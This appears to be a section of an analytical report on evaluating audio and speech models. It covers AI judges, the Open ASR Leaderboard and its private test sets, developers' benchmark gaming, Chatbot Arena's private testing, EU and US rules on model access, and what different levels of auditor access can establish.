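A judge with public weights would solve the retirement problem, since anyone could keep a copy. Manakul and colleagues tested two downloadable audio-language models as judges on 7,800 pairs of answers. Each judge had to choose the first answer, the second or a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

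| Judge | Accuracy when reading the answers | Accuracy when hearing them | Correlation with human ranking when hearing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio (downloadable) | 34.9% | 32.9% | 0.615 |
| Typhoon2-Audio (downloadable) | 44.4% | 42.9% | 0.668 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 56.8% | 56.1% | 0.973 |
| GPT-4o Audio (closed) | 57.3% | 55.6% | 0.973 |

Measured by accuracy, the downloadable models lost only 2.0 and 1.5 points when they moved from text to sound, about the same as GPT-4o Audio. Manakul and colleagues nevertheless stress how much these models lost, and used only closed judges in the rest of the study. Most of the gap between the downloadable and closed models was already there when they read the answers as text, so the downloadable models' main weakness was in judging, and hearing was a smaller problem. Better open-weight text models could therefore close much of the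 gap wherever a judge needs only the words.

*AHELM* compared text judges by how closely they agreed with human grades on 197 answers, using a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Among the closed judges, GPT-4o scored 83.8% and Claude 4 Sonnet 76.8%. Among the open-weight judges, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 72.4% and two Llama models scored 68.6% and 51.2%. Qwen was 4.4 points behind Claude, a smaller gap than the 7 points between Claude and GPT-4o.

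Even GPT-4o matched the human rater's grade exactly only 50.8% of the time. Its average grade was about a quarter of a point lower, and it gave full marks to only half of the 58 answers that people gave a 5. Only one person graded each answer, so some of the disagreement may come from the human raters.

Another approach is for a team to train its own judge, because it can then publish the weights, which users of Gemini cannot do. *SpeechCritic* (2026) describes a speech judge trained on a small number of human preferences. When comparing clips for audio artefacts, such as clicks and distortion, most people on the panel called a tie in 87.9% of cases, the trained judge in 87.8% and an ordinary Gemini judge in 57.4%. However, the trained judge and the panel may not have called the same ties, and the judge named a winner much more often than people did on emotion and timing.

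The 2026 evidence on open-weight judges is limited. The *VākQA* result comes from one language with relatively little training data, so it probably understates how well such judges work in English.

### Choosing a scorer

Multiple-choice questions need no judge, so anyone can rescore the answers for as long as the files exist. However, a test limited to fixed answers cannot measure how well a model describes a scene or holds a conversation. Exact matching also penalises a correct answer in the wrong format. In *AHELM*, Qwen2.5-Omni was asked for a single word naming an emotion, but it gave the word and then an explanation. *AHELM* found that open-weight models were generally worse at following such instructions, so this kind of scoring can understate how well they understand audio.

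A benchmark with a fixed open-weight judge can keep open-ended questions and grade a model released in 2030 by the same standard as one released today. Testers would also need to fix the judge's numerical precision and software, since these can change its output. Fixing the judge also preserves its mistakes, so a judge that is weak in Telugu stays weak, and new models may eventually give better answers than it can recognise.

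Human raters are the standard against which other scorers are judged, and their ratings are the only direct evidence of what listeners prefer. But they are slow and expensive, and nobody can reassemble the same panel a year later. Raters also disagree with each other. In *DRAMA-Eval*, the automated judge agreed more with the majority view of several annotators than with single annotators on every quality tested, which suggests that one rater per clip is too few. When most pairs end in a tie, as with audio artefacts in *SpeechCritic*, even a large panel will struggle to separate two systems.

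Using a closed judge is reasonable when it agrees with people much better than the alternatives do, as Gemini did in Telugu, but the benchmark's maintainers then need a plan for replacing it. They can publish every answer and grade, along with a set of answers graded by people, so that others can check each new judge against the same human grades. While the old judge is still available, they can also have it and the new judge grade the same saved answers. If the two judges' scores differ by the same amount for every model, a single correction converts the old scores to the new scale; otherwise, the new judge has to regrade every old answer. *AHELM*'s outputs are public, so anyone can make this comparison for its leaderboard until OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o.

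## What can a ranking of open against closed models show?

A leaderboard runs open-weight and closed models on the same recordings and scores them with the same program, which removes many of the differences that make results from separate papers hard to compare. The Open ASR Leaderboard does this for speech recognition. Its organisers publish the scripts and most of the recordings, so outsiders can check how they arrived at most of the scores.

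### How a system gets its score

Anyone can propose a model through GitHub. The organisers rerun the contributor's scripts on their own A100 processor before listing the model. According to Srivastav and colleagues, contributors had added 56 of the 86 systems this way by 27 March 2026. For closed systems, the scripts send the recordings to the company's API.

Each transcript then goes through the same normaliser. It closely follows Whisper's, so it may still suit some systems better than others. The scoring program calculates a WER for each test set and takes an unweighted average, so three hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings.

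The ranking marks each system as open with a "yes" or a "no". Srivastav and colleagues do not state the rule, but in practice a "yes" means that people can download the weights and rerun the test. The 74 systems they count as open include both Whisper and Voxtral Small, whose developers withheld the training data, and a version of OWSM, which outsiders can retrain. A yes-or-no column also cannot show licence terms, such as a ban on commercial use or NVIDIA's requirement that users of its Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 model credit the company.

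### The results of March 2026

The leaderboard has separate rankings for English clips of up to 30 seconds, for five other European languages, and for longer English recordings.

| Ranking | Best open model | Best closed model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English clips | Cohere Labs Transcribe, 5.42% | Zoom Scribe v1, 5.47% | Open, by 0.05 points |
| German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese | Mistral's Voxtral Small, 3.70% | ElevenLabs Scribe v2, 2.67% | Closed, by 1.03 points |
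| Long English recordings | Cohere Labs Transcribe, 9.73% | ElevenLabs Scribe v2, 7.32% | Closed, by 2.41 points |

Open and closed models performed almost equally well on short English clips. In the other two rankings, ElevenLabs made about a quarter fewer errors than the best open model. Closed models took the first four places on long recordings, but Google's Chirp, also closed, had an error rate of 13.0% and finished behind seven open models.

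Srivastav and colleagues say it is not known exactly why the closed systems lead on long recordings. They suggest that the companies may have tuned their models for particular kinds of speech. Other possible causes are how much audio a model takes in at once, how the software splits up a recording, and how each system handles hesitations and repetitions.

Differences in how the software cuts up recordings make this comparison uneven. An open entry is a model plus a script that anyone can read, while a closed entry is a complete service that may also remove silence or correct the transcript. OpenAI's rules for long recordings lowered Whisper's average error rate by one point in the company's own tests, which included all four collections in this ranking. Some of ElevenLabs' 2.41-point lead may therefore come from the software around its model. This doesn't matter to a customer who only wants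 a good transcript, but a researcher can't conclude from the ranking that closed models are better at understanding long speech.

The organisers also measure speed, as the hours of audio a model transcribes in one hour. On short English clips, Cohere's model transcribed 525 hours and Voxtral Small 54. NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 transcribed 3,390, with an error rate of 6.05%. The closed systems have no speed figures. Timing an API would include the upload and any queue, and the tester wouldn't know what hardware the model ran on, so the result would not be comparable. Readers can therefore use the ranking to compare accuracy with speed only for the open models.

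Comparing the leaders also means comparing the best of 74 open models with the best of 12 closed ones. An open model came first in the published table for short English clips, but all six closed services in the table had lower error rates (5.47% to 7.12%) than the downloadable Whisper large-v3 (7.44%).

### How the table has changed

Leaderboard rankings can change within months. On 7 December 2026 Cohere released Transcribe 2, another downloadable model. *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it averaged 4.39% on the English sets, which put it first among open models and third overall, behind two commercial APIs. The order at the top had reversed since March.

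Faisal gives Cohere's earlier model a score of 6.26%, up from 5.42% in March. The most likely reason is a change in the test. According to the model card for OpenMOSS's *MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B*, the leaderboard no longer included TED-LIUM, the set of TED talks. Cohere's earlier model had an error rate of only 2.49% on those talks, so leaving them out would raise its average to 5.84%. If the organisers then added a harder set on which its error rate was about 9.2%, the average would be 6.26%.

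The organisers did add a test set shortly before Cohere's release. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 clips of workplace speech on which two other models had error rates near 10%. That fits the arithmetic, though the organisers may have made other changes. Either way, the difference between a December score and a March score is meaningless.

Voice Code Bench also measures whether models get exact details right, such as phone numbers, file paths and amounts of money, which WER doesn't show. Whisper large-v3 got 87.31% of the 1,482 details in the clips right and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 got 78.81%, a difference of about 126 details between two models with almost the same WER. The organisers grade these details with a fixed version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, so outsiders can keep a copy of it.

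OpenMOSS's model is an example of how a developer can train for the ranking without breaking any rules. According to its model card, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, on the leaderboard's training splits. These are recordings that the makers of the test collections set aside for training. The model's average is 4.87% over seven sets. The test recordings were separate, so this is not contamination, but a model tuned to these collections may do less well on other speech. OpenMOSS disclosed the practice, but a company with a closed model could do the same without telling anyone.

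Other rankings can have a different leader. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that a model sold through the API of the Chinese company StepFun led Artificial Analysis' index in September with 1.7%. That index uses different recordings, a different normaliser and a different averaging method.

### How large a gap has to be

Cohere's lead over Zoom in March was 0.05 points, averaged over eight test sets. A change of 0.4 points on any one set would cancel it. On the TED set, which lasts about three hours, or roughly 27,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace, that is about 110 more errors. Changing the scoring rules can have a larger effect. When Kacprzak and Fraś changed how they handled numbers, Whisper's error rate on European Parliament speeches moved by 1.1 points. A change of that size on one of the eight sets would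 move the average by 0.14 points, nearly three times Cohere's lead.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined whether leaderboards support claims that a model is "state of the art". Oh took the Open ASR Leaderboard's results for 39 models on eight English sets, as of 30 October 2025, and compared every pair of the top 20 models, 190 pairs in all. First and second place were 0.1075 points apart.

Oh applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one model's advantage across the test sets is too consistent to be luck. Only 17 pairs of models (8.95%) differed significantly. If all 20 models had been equally good, about eight pairs would have differed significantly by chance. But with eight test sets, the test can detect a difference only when nearly all of them favor the same model. Most of the other pairs could still differ in quality without the leaderboard having enough data to show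 it.

Three further checks ask what kind of lead the higher-ranked model has:

| Check | The lead fails if | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The average lead is at most 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across test sets | 30.0% |
| Consistency | The model wins on 60% of the test sets or fewer | 34.7% |
| Stability | Removing 20% of the test sets or fewer reverses the order | 32.1% |
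| Any of these | | 45.8% |

With eight test sets, the consistency check fails when the higher-ranked model wins on four or fewer. The stability check fails when removing a single set reverses the order, because removing two would already take out 25% of the sets. So in almost a third of the pairs, the order depended on one test set that the organisers could have left out.

An invented example shows how a model can fail all three. Model A is 0.8 points better than model B on one test set and 0.05 points worse on each of the other seven. Its average lead is

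(0.8 − 7 × 0.05) / 8 ≈ 0.056 points

That is about the size of Cohere's lead over Zoom. The standard deviation of the lead is 0.30, so the ratio is about 0.19. Model A wins on one of the eight sets, and it drops to second place if that set is removed.

Responding to the objection that people choosing a product need only the average, Oh agrees that an average helps them find a good model, but not that it supports a claim of general superiority. This seems right for the March results, from which it is safe to conclude that an open model was among the most accurate on short English clips, but not that open models have overtaken closed ones.

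Closed models' lead in the other European languages is much firmer. ElevenLabs beat Voxtral Small in all five, by 0.71 to 1.57 points, so removing any one language would leave the order unchanged. The gap is larger still on long recordings, but that ranking has only four test sets, too few for the Wilcoxon test to reach significance even if one model wins on all of them. A paired bootstrap over the individual recordings, as in the Turkish study, would be a better test. The organisers publish the scripts but no error ranges for the scores.

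### The private test sets

In May 2026 the organisers of the Open ASR Leaderboard added test recordings that they do not publish. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that a public test invites "benchmaxxing", improving a model's score on the test without improving its performance in real use. Developers might train on the test recordings or look for training data that closely resemble them.

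Two data companies supplied the new material, which totals 11 sets and about 30 hours of English. Appen provided seven sets with about 10 hours, and DataoceanAI provided four with nearly 20 hours. Some sets contain scripted reading and others contain conversation. The speakers have American, British, Canadian, Australian or Indian accents.

The organisers run the private test themselves on every model they list. They publish an overall average, in which the two suppliers count equally, and separate averages for scripted speech, conversation, American accents and other accents. They withhold the score for each set so that developers can't climb the ranking by working on one supplier's data or one accent. The main ranking leaves out the private sets by default. If a visitor includes them, a column shows how far each model has moved. In November 2026 the organisers added more accents to the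 leaderboard (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*).

In July 2026, including the private test sets moved Zoom's closed Scribe v1 from fourth place to first. Developers of the open models that had ranked above it may have tuned them more closely to the public sets. Or Zoom's system may be better at conversation and unfamiliar accents, or its training data may resemble the suppliers' recordings. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because they have neither the recordings nor the scores for each set.

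On the public sets, anyone with the weights can rerun the test, try another normaliser or look for mistakes in the reference transcripts, as Artificial Analysis did. Because the private sets are secret, outsiders have to trust the organisers' results on them. Three of the leaderboard paper's nine authors have an interest in the outcome because they work at NVIDIA, which had 18 of the 86 systems in March. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores.

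The organisers can test an open-weight model on their own computer, so nobody else receives the recordings. To test a closed model, they have to upload the recordings to the company's servers. The company doesn't get the reference transcripts, but it could transcribe 30 hours of speech accurately by hand without outsiders knowing. An agreement that forbids the company to keep the recordings would reduce this risk.

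In a comment on the announcement, Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, urged extra care about mixing the private sets into the evaluation, because Appen and DataoceanAI also sell data directly to companies that train speech recognisers. Chu also pointed out that many good public datasets get no attention because their creators have no sales teams.

A member of the organising team replied that they completely agreed, and that this was why the default average leaves out the new sets. They added that anyone can propose a dataset on GitHub. In the announcement, the organisers acknowledge that customers of either supplier could have an advantage. They asked both companies not to give the test recordings to clients, and they rely on having two suppliers to balance out any benefit from similar data. This helps if a developer bought from only one supplier, but a developer who bought from both would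 gain on every set.

Using both public and private test sets is a reasonable compromise as long as people read the two kinds of score together. A model that ranks high on the public sets but much lower on the private ones has probably been tuned to the public sets, or does poorly with some accents. A model that ranks high on both is likely to be good, although outsiders cannot confirm the private scores.

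### Testing many versions before release

A developer can also gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. The most detailed audit of this practice covers text and image chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, visitors type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

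*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that Arena let companies test unreleased versions under false names and publish only the score of the version they released. It counted 27 such versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on Arena's ranking for image questions. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories.

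Picking the best score among several versions of a model raises the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. The expected gain is about 0.56 standard errors for 2 versions, 1.5 for 10 and 2 for 27. Singh and colleagues checked this by submitting the same image model to Arena twice. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

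How much private testing raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues report that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but also a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more versions should raise the score more. Arena replied that the numbers depend on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions, and are unrelated to real scores on the site. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in after release.

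The uncertainty in the scores gives a rough idea of how much luck could add. Singh and colleagues report a margin of about 20 points either way for each of the identical copies, which implies a standard error of about 10. Luck alone would then lift the best of 27 equal versions by about 20 points. More votes would shrink both the margin and the gain, so luck could plausibly explain Arena's 11 points. A gain of 100 points would require real differences between the versions. Arena argues that a good benchmark should find the best version, but a version can also win votes because visitors like its style, even if it is no more accurate.

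Arena also rejected the test with identical copies because the margins of error of the two scores overlap. They do overlap, so the scores are consistent with equal quality, but this doesn't answer the complaint that a company with two attempts can publish the higher score. The software developer Simon Willison made a similar criticism of Arena's first response, in which the site stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. That policy lets a company choose its best version without showing how the others scored.

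On fairness, Arena said that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena promised to label its scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. Several of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, which competes on the site, as the paper discloses, and Arena was defending its own service.

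Part of the dispute arises because the two sides use "open" for different groups of models. Every vote gives a model's developer information about what users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and that the true share of open models was 40.9%. But the paper's open-weight and fully open-source shares add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

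Speech recognition developers can download the public recordings and test as many versions of a model as they like without asking permission. The ranking shows only the version they submit, whether the model is open or closed. Private test sets make such testing much harder, but a developer could still learn something from each set of averages by submitting one version after another. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues recommended a published limit, such as three versions at a time, and a rule that every score stays public. Hugging Face's announcement of the private speech sets mentions neither.

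## What do laws and access schemes give outside auditors?

Developers decide how much of a model to release, unless a law makes them publish more or gives an official auditor access that the public lacks. The European Union's AI Act does some of both, but its rules for models cover only "general-purpose" ones, which excludes most speech recognisers, speech synthesisers and music generators.

### Which audio models does the EU regulate?

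Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set two criteria for this. Training must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the model must generate language, as text or sound, or make images or video from text.

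For a typical language model, developers can estimate the number of operations from its size and its training data:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Liquid AI's LFM3 models have about 2 billion weights each. If each was trained on the full 22 trillion tokens that the company reports, its training took about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, which is above the threshold. Developers can also estimate the operations by multiplying the number of processors by their running time, top speed and average utilisation. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

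Passing this test does not settle the matter, because a model that does only one kind of task is still not general-purpose. The Commission's examples include four audio models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold:

| Model trained only to | Why it passes the test | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | It generates text | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Turn text into speech | It generates speech | No, if it does nothing else well |
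| Make music from descriptions and lyrics | Sung lyrics count as speech | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Make sound effects | It can produce some poor-quality speech | No, if it does nothing else well |

These rules therefore probably don't cover Whisper, Voxtral TTS and MusicGen, however much computing went into them. They are more likely to cover audio-language and omni models that answer questions, summarise and follow instructions.

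Under the Commission's guidelines, everything that a company develops from one large training run counts as a single model. Mistral built two of its Voxtral 3 transcription models from its own text models, so they might count as part of those text models and share their duties. Another company that adapted the same text model would take on duties only if it used more than a third of the original training computation. The guidelines have no example of a narrow speech model descended from a general one. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

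Developers whose models fall outside the rules do not have to tell the public anything about their training data, whether the models are open or closed. The Act does require companies to mark synthetic audio as artificial, a requirement that applied from 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale before August 2026. Marking helps listeners recognise a synthetic voice, but it does not help anyone check the voice model's published scores.

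### The open-source exemption

The EU AI Act sets five basic duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. A company whose model qualifies as free and open-source is exempt from three of them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Does an open-source model escape it? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the testing process and evaluation results | Yes |
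| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs | No |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | No |

A model counts as open-source under EU law only if its developer publishes the weights, information on the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's abilities and limits, and what a company needs to build the model into a product. The developer does not have to publish training data, training code or evaluation code, so an open-weight model can meet the EU standard and still fail the Open Source AI Definition.

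To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate agreement once a product has many users. The Apache 2.0 licence of the first Voxtral models would pass. MusicGen's non-commercial licence and the revenue cap on Fish Audio's Drama 3 would fail, although both models are probably too narrow for the exemption to matter. BLOOM's ban on certain harmful uses disqualified it from the open label under the Model Openness Framework, but it might pass here because the Commission accepts proportionate, non-discriminatory safety restrictions.

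The developer cannot charge for the model either. It can sell optional support or a premium version, so Mistral could sell API access to a model that anyone can also download. It cannot offer the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements. The Commission also treats collecting personal data as a kind of payment, unless the developer uses the data only for security. The developer of Apertus 1.5 records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy, so whether that model qualifies could depend on how the developer uses those records.

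A developer loses the exemption when its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this above 10²⁵ training operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A model trained on 22 trillion tokens, as LFM3 was, would pass that threshold at about 76 billion weights. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass the threshold. It must then meet all five basic duties, test the model for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents, even if anyone can download the weights.

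Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticised the exemption in 2024, when the Act was still a draft. They argued that it would make the open-source label valuable to companies that wanted to avoid scrutiny, because a vague summary of the training content would replace detailed documentation. The final Act kept this arrangement. They were right that the exempted documentation includes the evaluation results, but the public would not have seen those anyway, since companies give the documentation to the authorities only on request. The Act's justification is that published weights already make a model transparent. That is only partly true for someone rerunning a test, who also needs the prompts, software and normaliser behind the original score. The Act could have required open-source developers to publish their evaluation settings in return for the exemption, which would have taken them little effort.

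The Commission acknowledges that an open-source licence does not necessarily reveal much about training data, and gives this as its reason for still requiring a copyright policy and a training summary. But a tester can seldom learn from a summary whether a particular LibriSpeech recording was in the training data. Kalra points out that the legal concept of openness is based on documentation, while researchers need the training code and data themselves to reproduce a result.

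Batlle-Roca and colleagues warned that the exemption was making "open" an attractive label for music models too. The Commission's examples, published the same month as their paper, suggest that this incentive is weak, because a pure music generator has no duties to be exempted from. Companies may still want the label for marketing.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The first Voxtral models came out in July 2025, so if they are general-purpose, Mistral has the extra two years for them.

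A regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, also leaves the open-source exemption unchanged. However, the regulation gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, new powers over finished products. If a company builds a voice assistant on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office can in most cases inspect its premises and order it to keep data and documents.

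### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can proceed in steps:

1. The AI Office talks to the company informally. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice.
2. The Commission formally requests documents and information.
3. If the information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so.
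4. The Commission can require changes, restrict or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act mentions access through an API and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, letting the Commission demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

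The list does not name the training data, but it is not exhaustive, and the Commission can request information about the data separately. The company must also make sure that technical limits do not materially impede the evaluation. This would matter for a closed speech model, whose API may split recordings, filter answers or restrict the temperature setting.

The Commission can also make a company stop logging what the evaluators do. The organisers of the Open ASR Leaderboard cannot require this of the companies that receive their private recordings.

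The evaluators must be independent. The Commission checks whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and looks at contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also keep business secrets confidential, so an appointed auditor who reran a closed model's benchmark might not be able to publish the details others would need to repeat it.

The AI Office can evaluate a model only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risk, and a disputed word error rate would seldom be grounds for either. Companies that build on a model can lodge complaints, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to risks. Other researchers have no right under these provisions to use the Commission's access or to order an evaluation.

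Before August, companies could choose whether to give the Commission access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May 2026 OpenAI offered access to a new model, while Anthropic had held several meetings about its Claude Mythos model without agreeing to access. Both companies' talks with the Commission were about cybersecurity. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported a spokesperson's statement that the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

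Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission's first formal move was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They belong to the second step, so they don't show that the Commission has used its access to weights or source code.

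The European Commission mainly checks whether companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models keep to it. It warns that companies that haven't signed may face more requests for information and model access. Signatories include Google, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a thousand times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and nearly 400 times the estimated training compute of LFM3. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, covering matters such as its intended uses and the kinds of output it supports. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of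 catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish but must justify doing so.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with revenue above the same level to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

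These duties depend on the developer's size and, in California, the model's size too. California's law applies equally to models offered for download and through an API, and it has no equivalent of the EU's open-source exemption. The law concerns catastrophic harm, so publishing a speech recognition score that others can't reproduce would not violate it. The Illinois audits may eventually produce independent evidence about large omni models, but small speech developers are well below the revenue threshold in New York and California.

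### What different levels of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. The paper distinguishes levels of access by how much of a model's inner workings an auditor can see, and treats access to documents and staff as a separate kind. For a speech model, the levels would work roughly as follows.

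| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Outputs for recordings the auditor chooses | How often the model fails on those recordings, and for which speakers |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Some internal values, such as the probabilities of candidate words | Whether the model was unsure when it made a mistake, and possible signs of contamination |
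| Full weights ("white-box") | Everything inside the model, and the freedom to retrain it | Whether the model or the software around it causes a fault, and how the model behaves under the strongest attacks |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training records, code, internal test results and explanations | What was in the training data, and how many versions the company tested before choosing one |

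They argue against relying on queries because an auditor can test only a tiny share of possible inputs, and a model may behave well on those and badly elsewhere. Queries can also show that a model failed but not why, and they do not let the auditor test its components separately. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to a recording would do the most damage, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to find out whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

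Queries can still uncover serious faults, as an audit of Whisper showed. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers used 13,140 recordings of American English speakers, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed the recordings more than once, picked out those whose transcripts differed between runs, and checked these by hand for invented text. They found it in roughly 1% of the recordings, or about 130, and more often for speakers with aphasia.

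Comparing runs saved the researchers from checking every transcript, but it could miss made-up text that Whisper produced in every run, so the true rate may be higher.

Fortune (2024) gives examples of text that Whisper invented. When one speaker described "two other girls and one lady", Whisper added that they were Black. Elsewhere it made up a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics". The first error adds four words to a six-word phrase, for a word error rate (WER) of 67%. If this happened in one of every hundred equally short clips, it would raise the average WER by less than 0.7 percentage points. Such a small change would be hard to notice in a benchmark score, but an invented drug in a medical record could be dangerous. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper where errors could seriously affect decisions, but hospitals used it to transcribe appointments.

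The audit also shows the limits of access to weights. Anyone can download Whisper, but in 2024 researchers were still unsure why it invented text. Developers had noticed that it tended to do so around pauses, background noise and music. Whisper's unpublished training data might help explain why, for example if many recordings had subtitles that did not match the sound. An open-weight model gives outsiders the third level of access in the table, but not the documents and staff included in the fourth.

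Companies object that giving auditors their weights could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need to take a copy away, because a company could let them run their own analyses on its servers, invite them to work on its premises, or bind them by contract. The EU's new regulation allows such arrangements. Another objection is that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still immature, so auditors may learn little from using them. The Whisper case partly supports this objection, but auditors can retrain a model and search for the inputs it handles worst without understanding how it works inside.

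The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor can prove that a transcription service invents text by querying it, but queries alone can't prove that it never does or show whether the company trained it on the test. There appears to be no published audit of a closed audio model in which outsiders had its weights or training records, so the evidence on what such access would add comes mainly from text and image models.

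### Access programmes and legal protection

Most independent researchers work without a regulator's backing and have to use the access that companies sell or donate. OpenAI has run a Researcher Access Program that gives academics credits for its API. Credits make a study cheaper, but the researcher can still only query the model, and the company can still retire it.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society, but the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models give researchers no similar right to examine models.

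Researchers who test safeguards also risk breaking a company's terms of use. To find out whether a speech service would imitate a politician, for example, a researcher would have to ask it to, which the service probably forbids. The company could close the researcher's account, which would end the study, or take legal action.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies commit not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing problems, and not to suspend their accounts for it. The second commitment is difficult in practice because a company has to tell researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers. The paper suggests that independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, and that researchers have a fair process for appealing against suspensions. The commitments would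 be voluntary, so a researcher's protection would still depend on the company.

US copyright law forbids people to bypass technical locks on software. Security researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the request failed after the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. The Office found that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. It reconsiders exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

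Testers can run a downloadable model on their own computers, and the developer cannot close their account or watch what they do. They still have to follow the licence, and imitating a real person's voice may require that person's consent.
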